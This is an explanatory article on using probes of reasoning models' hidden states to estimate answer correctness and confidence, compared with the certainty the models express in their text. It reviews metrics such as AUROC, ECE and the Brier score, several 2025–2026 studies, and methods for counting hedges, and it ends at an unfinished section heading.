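# Hidden confidence in reasoning models compared with their verbalized certainty

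## Reasoning traces, hidden states and probes

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. Its verbalized certainty is the confidence it expresses in what it writes, by hedging, asserting, giving a percentage or announcing a conclusion. Its hidden confidence is an estimate made by a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers the model computes while it writes. The two often differ. A model can go on deliberating in the text after its answer has become predictable from those numbers, and it can sound sure of an answer that the classifier rates as probably wrong.

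An invented example shows the parts. A user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and the model writes:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so I subtract 6: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Wait, let me check the overlap. The multiples of 15 are 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That is six. So the answer is 47.

This passage is a reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer. The first "47" is an intermediate answer, a candidate answer to the whole problem that appears inside the trace. The 33 is not one, because it answers only part of the problem. At "Wait" the model begins backtracking, which means going back to revise or re-check something. Here the check confirms the answer. Models do this repeatedly in real traces. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, ran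 an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH and extracted 6,259 intermediate answers, about six per problem.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer revises a vector (a long list of numbers) for that token. The token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes an early probe of two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, which makes 131,072 numbers for a single token. A token's hidden states can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Anything a researcher reads from the hidden state at the first "47" was therefore available before the model wrote "Wait".

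### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a chosen property, while the model stays unchanged. Suppose the property is whether an intermediate answer is correct. The researcher runs the model on many problems and saves the hidden state at the last token of each intermediate answer, from one chosen layer. Each saved state gets the label 1 if the answer matches the reference solution and 0 if it does not. A logistic regression then turns a hidden state h into a probability:

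p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Adding b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and p is 0.69.

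Training finds the w and b that minimize the average cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For a correct answer, the penalty is 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it, which is why researchers speak of a direction for correctness or for confidence.

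Researchers must test the probe on questions that were not in its training data. Hidden states have many dimensions, and labelled answers are scarce. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used 24,576 features for each of 680 answers to school mathematics problems. A regression with that many weights can fit almost any set of labels. Kirin therefore compressed the features, penalized large weights, and kept all answers to the same question together in either the training or the test data. Splitting by question matters a great deal for reasoning traces, where one question yields many answers. If researchers split the answers at random, a probe can score well just by recognizing the question. Kirin reports that this kind of leakage had inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

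A probe with these labels is a correctness probe. An answer probe is trained the same way, but its labels are the final answers that the model will give, right or wrong. The classifier can be nonlinear or use more than one token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the final answer little better than chance, so they switched to a probe that pools the states of many tokens.

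### Ranking and calibration

Suppose we want to evaluate a correctness probe that has scored ten intermediate answers, five of them correct. The last column of the table gives each score p rescaled to 5 × (p − 0.8).

| Answer | Correct? | Probe's score p | Stretched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| B | yes | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| C | yes | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| D | no | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| E | yes | 0.92 | 0.60 |
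| F | yes | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| G | no | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| H | no | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| I | no | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| J | no | 0.80 | 0.00 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer D scores above the correct answers E and F, but the other 23 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92.

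Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers a probe scores at 0.8 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose there are two bins of five answers. In the upper bin, the original scores average 0.948 and four answers are correct, a gap of 0.148. In the lower bin, they average 0.852 and one answer is correct, a gap of 0.652. The ECE is therefore 0.40. This probe ranks the answers very well, but its scores average 0.90 when only half the answers are correct.

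Stretching the scores does not change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the bins now average 0.74 and 0.26, against observed rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and the ECE drops to 0.06. No rescaling that preserves the order can change an AUROC, so *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) could compare models' confidence ratings by AUROC without calibrating them.

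A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a probe is useful either. A probe that gave all ten answers a score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better. It is 0.37 for the original scores, 0.12 for the stretched ones and 0.25 for the constant 0.5. By that measure the original probe does worse than the constant score, even though it ranks the answers well. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

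Real probes can also rank answers well while being poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained a correctness probe on logic puzzles and tested it on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its AUROC of 0.81 matched that of a probe trained on AIME problems (0.80), but its ECE was 0.31 against 0.10. The test set had only 30 problems with 323 intermediate answers, so the match in AUROC is approximate, but the calibration gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. On 245 sentences that a model had written itself, Azaria and Mitchell's best probe had an AUROC of 0.76, but a cut-off of 0.5 classified only 64% of the sentences correctly because the scores were too high. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Poor calibration is acceptable for picking the best of several answers, but not for a rule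 such as "stop reasoning at 0.9".

### Three meanings of internal confidence

Researchers use "internal confidence" for three different things: the probability that an answer is correct, the degree to which the model has settled on an answer, and the internal state behind the confidence the model would report if asked. They are easy to confuse because they usually rise and fall together.

These measures diverge when a model is firmly settled on a wrong answer. Suppose that in the example the model fails to subtract the overlap, writes 33 + 20 = 53, then writes "Wait", recounts the 33 and the 20, and confirms 53. A correctness probe might give that answer a probability of 0.2. Forced answering, which cuts the trace at some point and makes the model answer at once, might produce 53 in nearly every attempt. If the user asks for a percentage, the model might write 85%. These numbers are compatible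 because the probe estimates whether the answer is correct, forced answering measures how likely the model is to give that answer, and the stated percentage is generated text with its own causes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define when a model has "settled" on an answer to a yes-or-no question. At each token they compute δ, the log-probability of a "yes" verdict minus that of a "no" verdict if the model had to give one at that point. The model counts as settled from the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% against 12%), as long as the favoured answer doesn't change before the answer appears in the text. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model 64 problems that ask whether a + b is greater than c + d, and it got 84.4% right. In eight of the runs that ended wrong, the model had settled on the wrong verdict,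 on average about 19 tokens before it stated it. The measure uses the model's output probabilities and needs no probe, though on companion tasks a linear readout from hidden states recovered δ with correlations of 0.93 and above. The results show that a model can have a strong and stable preference for a false answer, but these were toy problems with verdicts after a few dozen tokens, so the length of the lead is weak evidence about long traces.

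This also happens on less artificial material. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering multiple-choice questions about images, and ranks the options at five points in the model's reasoning. On average across five sets of questions, the wrong option ranked first by the midpoint and stayed there to the end in 33.8% of the errors.

A model has settled on an answer only if that answer stays the same as the trace continues. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies forced answering to arithmetic traces and counts an early correct answer only if no later answer is wrong. By that standard, models settled near the end of the trace, even where they could sometimes answer correctly from the prompt alone. A diagnostic can therefore detect an answer that the model has not settled on.

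Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced one model's stated confidence to an internal state that forms just after the answer, before any request for a rating, and that the model later retrieves. This state may be separate from the internal signal for correctness. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over repeated attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. Both worked, but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. This is weaker evidence of separate signals than it appears, because probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores, and Miao and Ungar found a similarity of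 up to 0.26 when they computed the directions differently.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that a model's stated confidence is closer to a readiness to stand by its answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is true. Kumaran had four models without long reasoning answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Ratings on a verbal scale predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Numerical ratings mostly did the same, with at least one exception.

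### Earlier work

Research on these questions began before reasoning models existed. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were badly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had more success with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability it gave to "True". They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, using 30 sampled answers per trivia question as the standard. This training altered the whole model, so the method was not a probe in the sense above. The resulting score reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, which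 rose to 0.853 once that task and two others were added to the training data. Azaria and Mitchell left the models unchanged and trained a small neural network on their hidden states. They fed in 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, one at a time, training the network on five topics and testing it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, while direct prompting of the weaker model barely beat chance. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes how later researchers built linear classifiers for the same purpose, while *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) disputes that hidden states reflect truthfulness more than the recall of knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell tested single sentences, and they warned that the hidden states in a longer response might mix correct and incorrect material, so a probe would have to separate the latest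 statement from everything before it.

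## Reading whether an intermediate answer is correct

A simple probe can distinguish correct intermediate answers from wrong ones much better than chance, at least in mathematics. The main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, in which Zhang and colleagues trained 24 correctness probes, one for each combination of six reasoning models and four problem sets. It is harder to establish how much of the signal concerns the particular answer rather than the problem.

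### From a trace to a score

Zhang and colleagues let a model write traces of up to 30,000 tokens and discard any that do not finish. They split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and start a new chunk at each paragraph that contains one of seven expressions that suggest a change of course: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". A second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the intermediate answer from each chunk that has one and uses the reference answer to mark it correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues then merge each chunk without an answer into the closest chunk that has one. If "Wait" opened a new paragraph in the example with the 47, that trace would yield two chunks, both labelled correct.

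The input to the probe is e, the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk. Because of the merging, that token can lie some way past the answer itself. The probe is a small network with two layers:

p = sigmoid(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

The first layer combines the entries of e into 16 or 32 new numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the second layer turns the rest into a single score. Zhang and colleagues also try a version without the first layer, which is the logistic regression described earlier. They train all versions with a weighted cross-entropy:

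L = −(1/N) Σ [wα y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones in the training data. It is included because strong models answer mostly correctly. On MATH, 77% of the training answers from R1-Distill-Llama-8B were correct, so w is about 0.30. Zhang and colleagues choose the factor α by trial and settled on 2 for this probe, so a correct answer counts 0.6 times as much as a wrong one. This weighting makes the probe less likely to label every answer correct, but it also shifts the probabilities. With α = 2, the loss weights the training data as if two thirds of the answers were correct. Good calibration therefore depends partly on choosing α well or by luck.

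For each probe, Zhang and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings, ranked them by accuracy on held-out data, and chose the smallest network among the top ten. In 15 of the 24 cases, that network had no hidden layer, so the probe was linear. They conclude that hidden states encode correctness linearly. But choosing the smallest network favours linear probes, so the count supports a slightly weaker claim, that a linear probe often came close to the best accuracy.

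### Results on the same kind of problem

Five of the six models are from the R1-Distill series. These are Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its larger model R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The problems come from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems at school level), MATH, AIME and KnowLogic (synthetic multiple-choice logic puzzles). The probes are tested on different problems from those used to train them. For AIME, they are trained on the 1983 to 2024 competitions and tested on the 2025 competition.

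For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC is 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Larger models generally gave better probes, and in mathematics the Qwen models gave better probes than the Llama models. Zhang and colleagues summarize the results as an AUROC above 0.7 and an ECE below 0.1. This is a little generous, because the KnowLogic AUROC is 0.67 and six of the 24 ECE values lie between 0.10 and 0.14, four of them on AIME. Only the three printed as 0.10 could have been below 0.1 before rounding.

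The AIME figures are the least reliable. The test has 30 problems, and some models had fewer after unfinished traces were removed. Zhang and colleagues highlight an AUROC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but it was computed from only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the paper's accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the answers (roughly 40) were correct. Labeling every answer incorrect would therefore be about 88% accurate, compared with 85% for the probe. On MATH, the same calculation implies that about 70% of the test answers were correct, so the probe's 80% accuracy is a real improvement over labeling every answer correct.

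This model's probe has a Brier score of 0.14 on MATH, where always guessing the true rate of correct answers would score about 0.21. On KnowLogic it scores 0.23, compared with about 0.25 for the constant guess, so the probe has learned very little there. The probe for QwQ-32B is also weak on GSM8K. It catches 99% of the correct answers, but only because it labels nearly every answer correct.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections, one of which concerns unfinished traces. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 tokens when they used their probe to stop reasoning early, which saved about 24% of the tokens at nearly the same accuracy. When Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of its traces exceeded that limit. But the early-stopping experiment used MATH, and the limit for the probe results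 was 30,000 tokens, within which the same model finished 29 of the 30 AIME problems. Unfinished traces therefore matter little for the probe results, except perhaps for the smallest model on the logic puzzles, where only 762 of at most 1,000 training problems remained.

The other objection is contamination. MATH was public before the models were trained, so a probe might detect that the model has memorized an answer. To avoid this problem, Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back to an earlier position. Linear probes predicted whether the model's final expression would be right. They did better than chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 at the end. Memorized benchmark problems cannot explain that result, but it is still unknown how much they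 inflate probe scores for a large model on MATH.

### Transfer to other problems

A correctness probe that worked only on the dataset it was trained on would have limited use. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each cell lists the AUROC, then the ECE.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
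| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 / 0.10 | – |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probe loses almost no performance when transferred between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, its ranking again holds up better than its calibration, as with the logic-trained probe in the earlier example. Calibration probably suffers because 77% of the answers in the MATH training data are correct, compared with about 12% in the AIME test, so a probe trained on MATH gives scores that are much too high on AIME. Rescaling the scores with a few labelled AIME answers might correct much of this.

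From mathematics to logic the ranking itself is weak, at 0.56 and 0.63. Part of the trouble lies in the logic puzzles, because even a probe trained on them gets only 0.67. For the other five models, probes trained on MATH score between 0.63 and 0.76 on KnowLogic. Good transfer within mathematics is not universal either. For QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH has an AUROC of 0.55 on GSM8K, which is close to useless. (The transfer tables for these five models repeat the same in-distribution values for every model, and these conflict with figures elsewhere in the paper, so it is safer to ignore the gains and losses listed there and use only the transfer scores themselves.)

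Later papers broadly agree that probes transfer less reliably to more distant data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carry over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but unreliably to other domains. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports weaker transfer even within mathematics. Its probe's AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27 in all six transfers between GSM8K and MATH. In five of them, the probe did worse than a score that needs no probe, the probability of a "yes" when a model judges the answer. The two datasets also differed in numerical precision and permitted reply length, so the drop may not come from the problems themselves. But practitioners would face such changes too, and would need some labelled answers from the new setting to check whether an old probe still works.

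### Before the answer is written

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hidden states predict an answer's correctness before the model writes it. They took the state at the end of every paragraph inside a chunk, labeled it by whether the coming answer was correct, and trained a new probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Accuracy peaks at 79%. It is 14 points below that peak at 10% of the way through the chunk, 10 points below it halfway through, and 5 points below it at 95%. Accuracy rises steeply in the first tenth of the chunk, changes little for a long stretch, and rises again just before the answer. The ECE is lowest, at 0.03, about 60% of the way through.

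Accuracy is about 65% after a tenth of the chunk and 69% halfway. About 70% of the test answers are correct, so always guessing "correct" would do as well or better, and accuracy alone is poor evidence for foresight here. The early states may still hold information, because the training loss gives extra weight to wrong answers, which lowers accuracy somewhat. The AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, also rises toward the answer.

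A prediction made "before the answer" in one chunk may still come after an answer in an earlier chunk. The test set contains 3,380 chunks from 491 problems, almost seven per problem, so about 85% of the chunks begin after the model has written at least one intermediate answer. In the example, the model has already written 47 when the second chunk opens with "Wait, let me check the overlap". A probe that recognized the first 47 as correct would predict the second one correctly without looking ahead. Testing only the first chunk of each trace would be fairer.

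David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, avoids this problem by starting at the beginning of the trace. He gave Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, 1,500 MATH problems, half easy (levels 1 and 2) and half hard (levels 4 and 5). The model could write at most 512 tokens per problem. At ten points between token 4 and token 512, he averaged the last layer's states over the four most recent tokens, compressed the average to at most 128 numbers, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer would be correct. He trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the other 20%.

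After four tokens, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. A baseline that combined next-token entropy (how uncertain the model is about the next token) with the length of the text so far reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at token 8, more than 0.21 below the probe. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances after a few tokens.

But four tokens is only a phrase like "Okay, let me see", so almost everything in the hidden states at that point comes from the question, and David's questions vary widely in difficulty. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its correct answers were on easy problems and about 82% of its wrong answers were on hard ones. A score based only on whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

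David tested whether the probe detects only the difference between easy and hard problems by measuring its AUROC within each group. Between token 4 and token 32, it rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on easy problems and from 0.72 to 0.76 on hard ones. So the probe picks up more than the split into easy and hard, but perhaps not more than a finer measure of difficulty, since each group still mixes two levels and many topics. He ran each problem once, without random sampling, so we cannot tell from his data whether the probe detects a hard problem or an attempt that is going badly. Kirin made that comparison in a different model and found that, across questions, early hidden states added little to a baseline that included difficulty, though they still distinguished between two answers to the same question.

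David also warns against reading too much into the probe's decline at later positions. Easy problems finish early and leave the sample, which shrinks from 1,500 traces at token 4 to 566 at token 512. The remaining problems are mostly hard, so the probe is tested on a different mix of problems at each position. Those 566 traces also hit the length limit, and many probably never reached an answer. If so, the label "incorrect" partly means "too long", and the probe may have learned to predict length. He adds that his leakage checks might have missed subtle clues to the answer, such as parts of the right number.

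### Does training on long reasoning strengthen the signal?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models acquire the signal when they learn to write long chains of thought. As evidence, they compare R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family without this training. The instruct model solves MATH problems in its usual short style, and they train a probe on the last hidden state of each solution. This probe is much worse at both ranking and calibration than the reasoning model's probe, even when they test the latter on final answers only.

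The comparison between the two models varies more than their training. The instruct model's probe reads states from a short solution written once, while the reasoning model's probe reads them from a long trace in which the model may have checked its result several times. A result that has survived several checks is more likely to be right, and a probe could pick that up from the contents of the trace even if the model had no special ability to judge itself. Each problem also gives the reasoning model's probe about six labelled examples, but the instruct model's probe only one. A better test would give both models the same traces to read and train both probes on equal numbers of answers. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that the origin of the ability remains unclear.

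Other results make it unlikely that long-reasoning training creates the signal from nothing. Azaria and Mitchell found a related signal in models that predate reasoning models. David also found an above-chance signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a strong signal across nine models with and without reasoning training.

Training might still make correctness easier to read from the hidden state. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen3-8B that reads the state just before the final answer. On mathematics benchmarks that differ from its training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. After further reinforcement learning with a recipe meant to improve calibration, a new probe on the resulting model was modestly better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929, but less well calibrated,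 with an ECE of 0.143. This is weak support for the idea that long reasoning is what matters, because the result comes from one model that could already reason, and the extra training may have changed which problems the model gets wrong.

### Tests on newer reasoning models

Several groups tried correctness probes on newer models in 2026, mostly on final answers or single steps. The closest to the original is *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), which used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in reasoning mode on hard mathematics problems. The probe is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of each step and estimates whether the trace will end in a correct answer. On held-out problems, the AUROC was 0.81 for both models, and the scores were well calibrated.

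The number is close to that of Zhang and colleagues, but Subhnil and colleagues also tested how well they could predict correctness without the hidden states. They trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as how often sentences verify or backtrack, where the final answer appears and how long the sentences are. It reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. They had decided before the evaluation to credit the hidden states only if the probe beat the classifier by at least 0.05, and it did not. The probe's advantage was still statistically reliable, and adding its score to the text features improved the prediction. So the hidden states contributed something, but fairly crude features of the text could achieve much of what the probe did.

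Subhnil and colleagues also found that a probe with good overall calibration can miss many errors. They restarted failed traces from many intermediate points and found that the model could still reach the right answer from every point tested in some traces, but only up to a particular step in others. At the end of the trace, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model gave a score of 0.5 or higher, and so missed the error, in 47% of the failures that stayed recoverable throughout and 81% of those that became unrecoverable partway. It missed failures on problems that the model could not solve from the start about as often as those that became unrecoverable. The probe could still be well calibrated because most traces were correct, so a wrong answer could score 0.6 and belong to a group in which 60% of the answers were right. Catching errors with such a probe therefore requires a cut-off above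 0.5. A second probe, trained differently, used the same hidden states but ranked the first two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so a single probe does not capture all the information in those states.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, studied factual questions instead of mathematics. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the answer in Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning. On new questions from the same trivia collection, the ECE was 0.015 and 0.023 respectively. On three other collections of factual questions, it ranged from 0.014 to about 0.1. On MATH problems, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated, much as Zhang and colleagues found with their probes on AIME. The best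 layers were about 60 to 65% of the way through the model, and performance on new datasets worsened toward the output. Zhang and colleagues used only the last layer, so a probe in the middle might have transferred better than theirs.

A probe can get a high pooled AUROC by recognizing which questions the model can answer, or which of its answers to one question is right. Xi and colleagues also measured the second ability separately, by sampling many answers to each question and computing the AUROC only among answers to the same question. This AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, below the pooled value on every dataset and no better than that from counting how often each answer came up. So picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as good as a majority vote.

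This matters for intermediate answers because all the answers in a trace are to the same problem. If a model first writes 53 and later 47 on an easy problem, a probe that only detects how easy the problem is will give both a high score. The AUROC values of Zhang and colleagues pool answers from all problems, so they don't measure how well the probe would tell the 53 from the 47. The results of Xi and colleagues suggest it might do so only moderately well, although they concern factual recall, which differs from mathematics, where an error can leave traces in the working.

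Some evidence suggests that probes can do better at this. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) trained transformer probes with fewer than 10 million parameters to judge single reasoning steps, to help choose among several sampled continuations. The labels came from either a larger model or the model under study. In mathematics, planning and general knowledge, the probes matched or beat process reward models (separate language models trained to grade reasoning steps) that were up to 810 times larger. The probes judged steps rather than complete answers, and the comparison with other graders does not give their accuracy within a problem. But recognizing that a question is easy does not help a probe choose among continuations of the same problem.

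## Measuring certainty in the reasoning text

A correctness probe produces a probability, but the text of a trace has no score attached. Before researchers can show that a model sounds surer than its hidden states suggest, they have to turn the text into a score as well. They can ask the model for a number, count hedges and assertions, count backtracking words, or have a text monitor (a second language model that reads the trace) judge whether the trace has declared an answer. These measures can disagree about the same trace. Suppose a model counts the multiples of 3 or 5 like this:

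> Maybe I should start with the multiples of 3. There are 33. There might be 20 multiples of 5. Maybe some numbers are in both lists, probably 6. So perhaps the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Confidence: 9 out of 10.

This trace has five hedges and no assertive word such as "certainly", so a hedge count rates it as very uncertain, although its stated confidence number indicates near certainty. It has no backtracking words, and a text monitor would probably report that the trace states 47.

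The hedges and the number conflict less than they seem to. The first "maybe" is about where to start, and the next three hedges are about single steps. Only "perhaps" qualifies the answer, and the 9 refers only to the answer. The model may also hedge out of habit, or give nearly every answer a 9. Researchers need many traces with known outcomes to find out which score correlates better with correctness.

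### Asking for a number

Researchers prompt the model for its confidence as a percentage, a digit or a phrase from a list, and a program extracts the reply. Phrases must then be converted to numbers. Kumaran and colleagues gave each confidence class the midpoint of its range, so a class covering 0.9 to 1.0 counts as 0.95.

Models use very few of the available numbers when stating their confidence. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models rated their confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 76.5% (Llama-4-Maverick) and 91.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of its total, and its most common rating was 90, 95 or 100. The paper attributes this to the frequency of round numbers in training text. Its evidence is that models print more round numbers when their output probabilities favour them, but this would be true whatever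 the cause.

The expected digit score recovers some of the lost detail. The model has to answer with one digit, and researchers average all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gives it:

E = Σ d · p(d), for d from 0 to 9

Suppose the model gives 9 a probability of 0.55, 8 a probability of 0.25, 5 a probability of 0.15 and 2 a probability of 0.05. The expected score is then E = 4.95 + 2.00 + 0.75 + 0.10 = 7.8. For another answer, it gives 9 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1, so E = 8.9. The model would most likely print 9 both times, but E is higher for the second answer. If some probability goes to tokens that are not digits, researchers have to rescale the digit probabilities to add up to 1. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, does this by applying a softmax to the confidence tokens alone.

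The average is only approximate for longer numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) applies the idea to two-digit percentages. The probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit, but commercial interfaces show them only for the tens digit the model wrote, so the method treats the two digits as independent. Suppose a model is equally likely to write 89 or 90, and writes 90. The tens digit averages 8.5 and the units digit is 0, so the method gives 85, although the true average is 89.5. The paper accepts such errors because the tens digit matters most.

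Even a single digit loses some information, because a model split evenly between 9 and 1 gets the same score of 5 as a model that is sure to write 5. There are also several ways to convert the digit to a probability. A 9 means 1.0 if the digits divide the range from 0 to 1 evenly, 0.9 if the question was "out of 10", and 0.95 if it stands for the top tenth of the range. The choice changes the ECE but not the AUROC.

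### Counting hedges and backtracking words

Counting hedges requires a list of hedging words. The list in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) is broad and includes "I think", "typically" and "approximately", so it would count "√2 is approximately 1.41" as a hedge even though the sentence expresses no doubt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower list and a second one for assertive words such as "clearly" and "definitely". The paper ignores a match if a negation comes within the three preceding words, so "not clearly" does not count as an assertion. Its two lists were for short explanations of moral verdicts, and long mathematical traces may need different ones.

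*SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes separate dictionaries of hedging and verifying phrases for each model. The method takes 90 of the model's traces and collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. It converts each phrase to a vector and compares it with the average vectors of known hedging phrases and known verifying phrases. It adds phrases that are clearly closer to one group to that group's dictionary and discards the rest. The final score relates hedging to verifying. This method accounts for differences in vocabulary between models, but it still cannot distinguish hedges about the answer from hedges about a step in the reasoning.

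Simply counting hedges also treats them all as equally strong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) merges variants such as "possible" and "possibly" before scoring them but keeps "probably" separate, because it expresses more confidence.

Hedges also don't always express doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review evidence that people hedge to be polite and sound certain to persuade, and models learn from text that people wrote. In the five commercial models they tested, the fit between such wording and correctness ranged from perfect to negative. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that six models that reason about images used more assertive words than hedges, but by different margins. It is therefore safer to compare a trace with other traces from the same model than with a fixed threshold.

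Backtracking words are easier to find because they often open a sentence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counts the share of sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among the first three words, since a "but" later in a sentence rarely signals backtracking. In three reasoning models, these words were about as common after the model had settled on its answer as before. A "wait" can therefore open a real revision or a check that changes nothing. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that models trained on another model's traces use "wait" far more than models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and that researchers disagree about what such words do.

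### Using a text monitor

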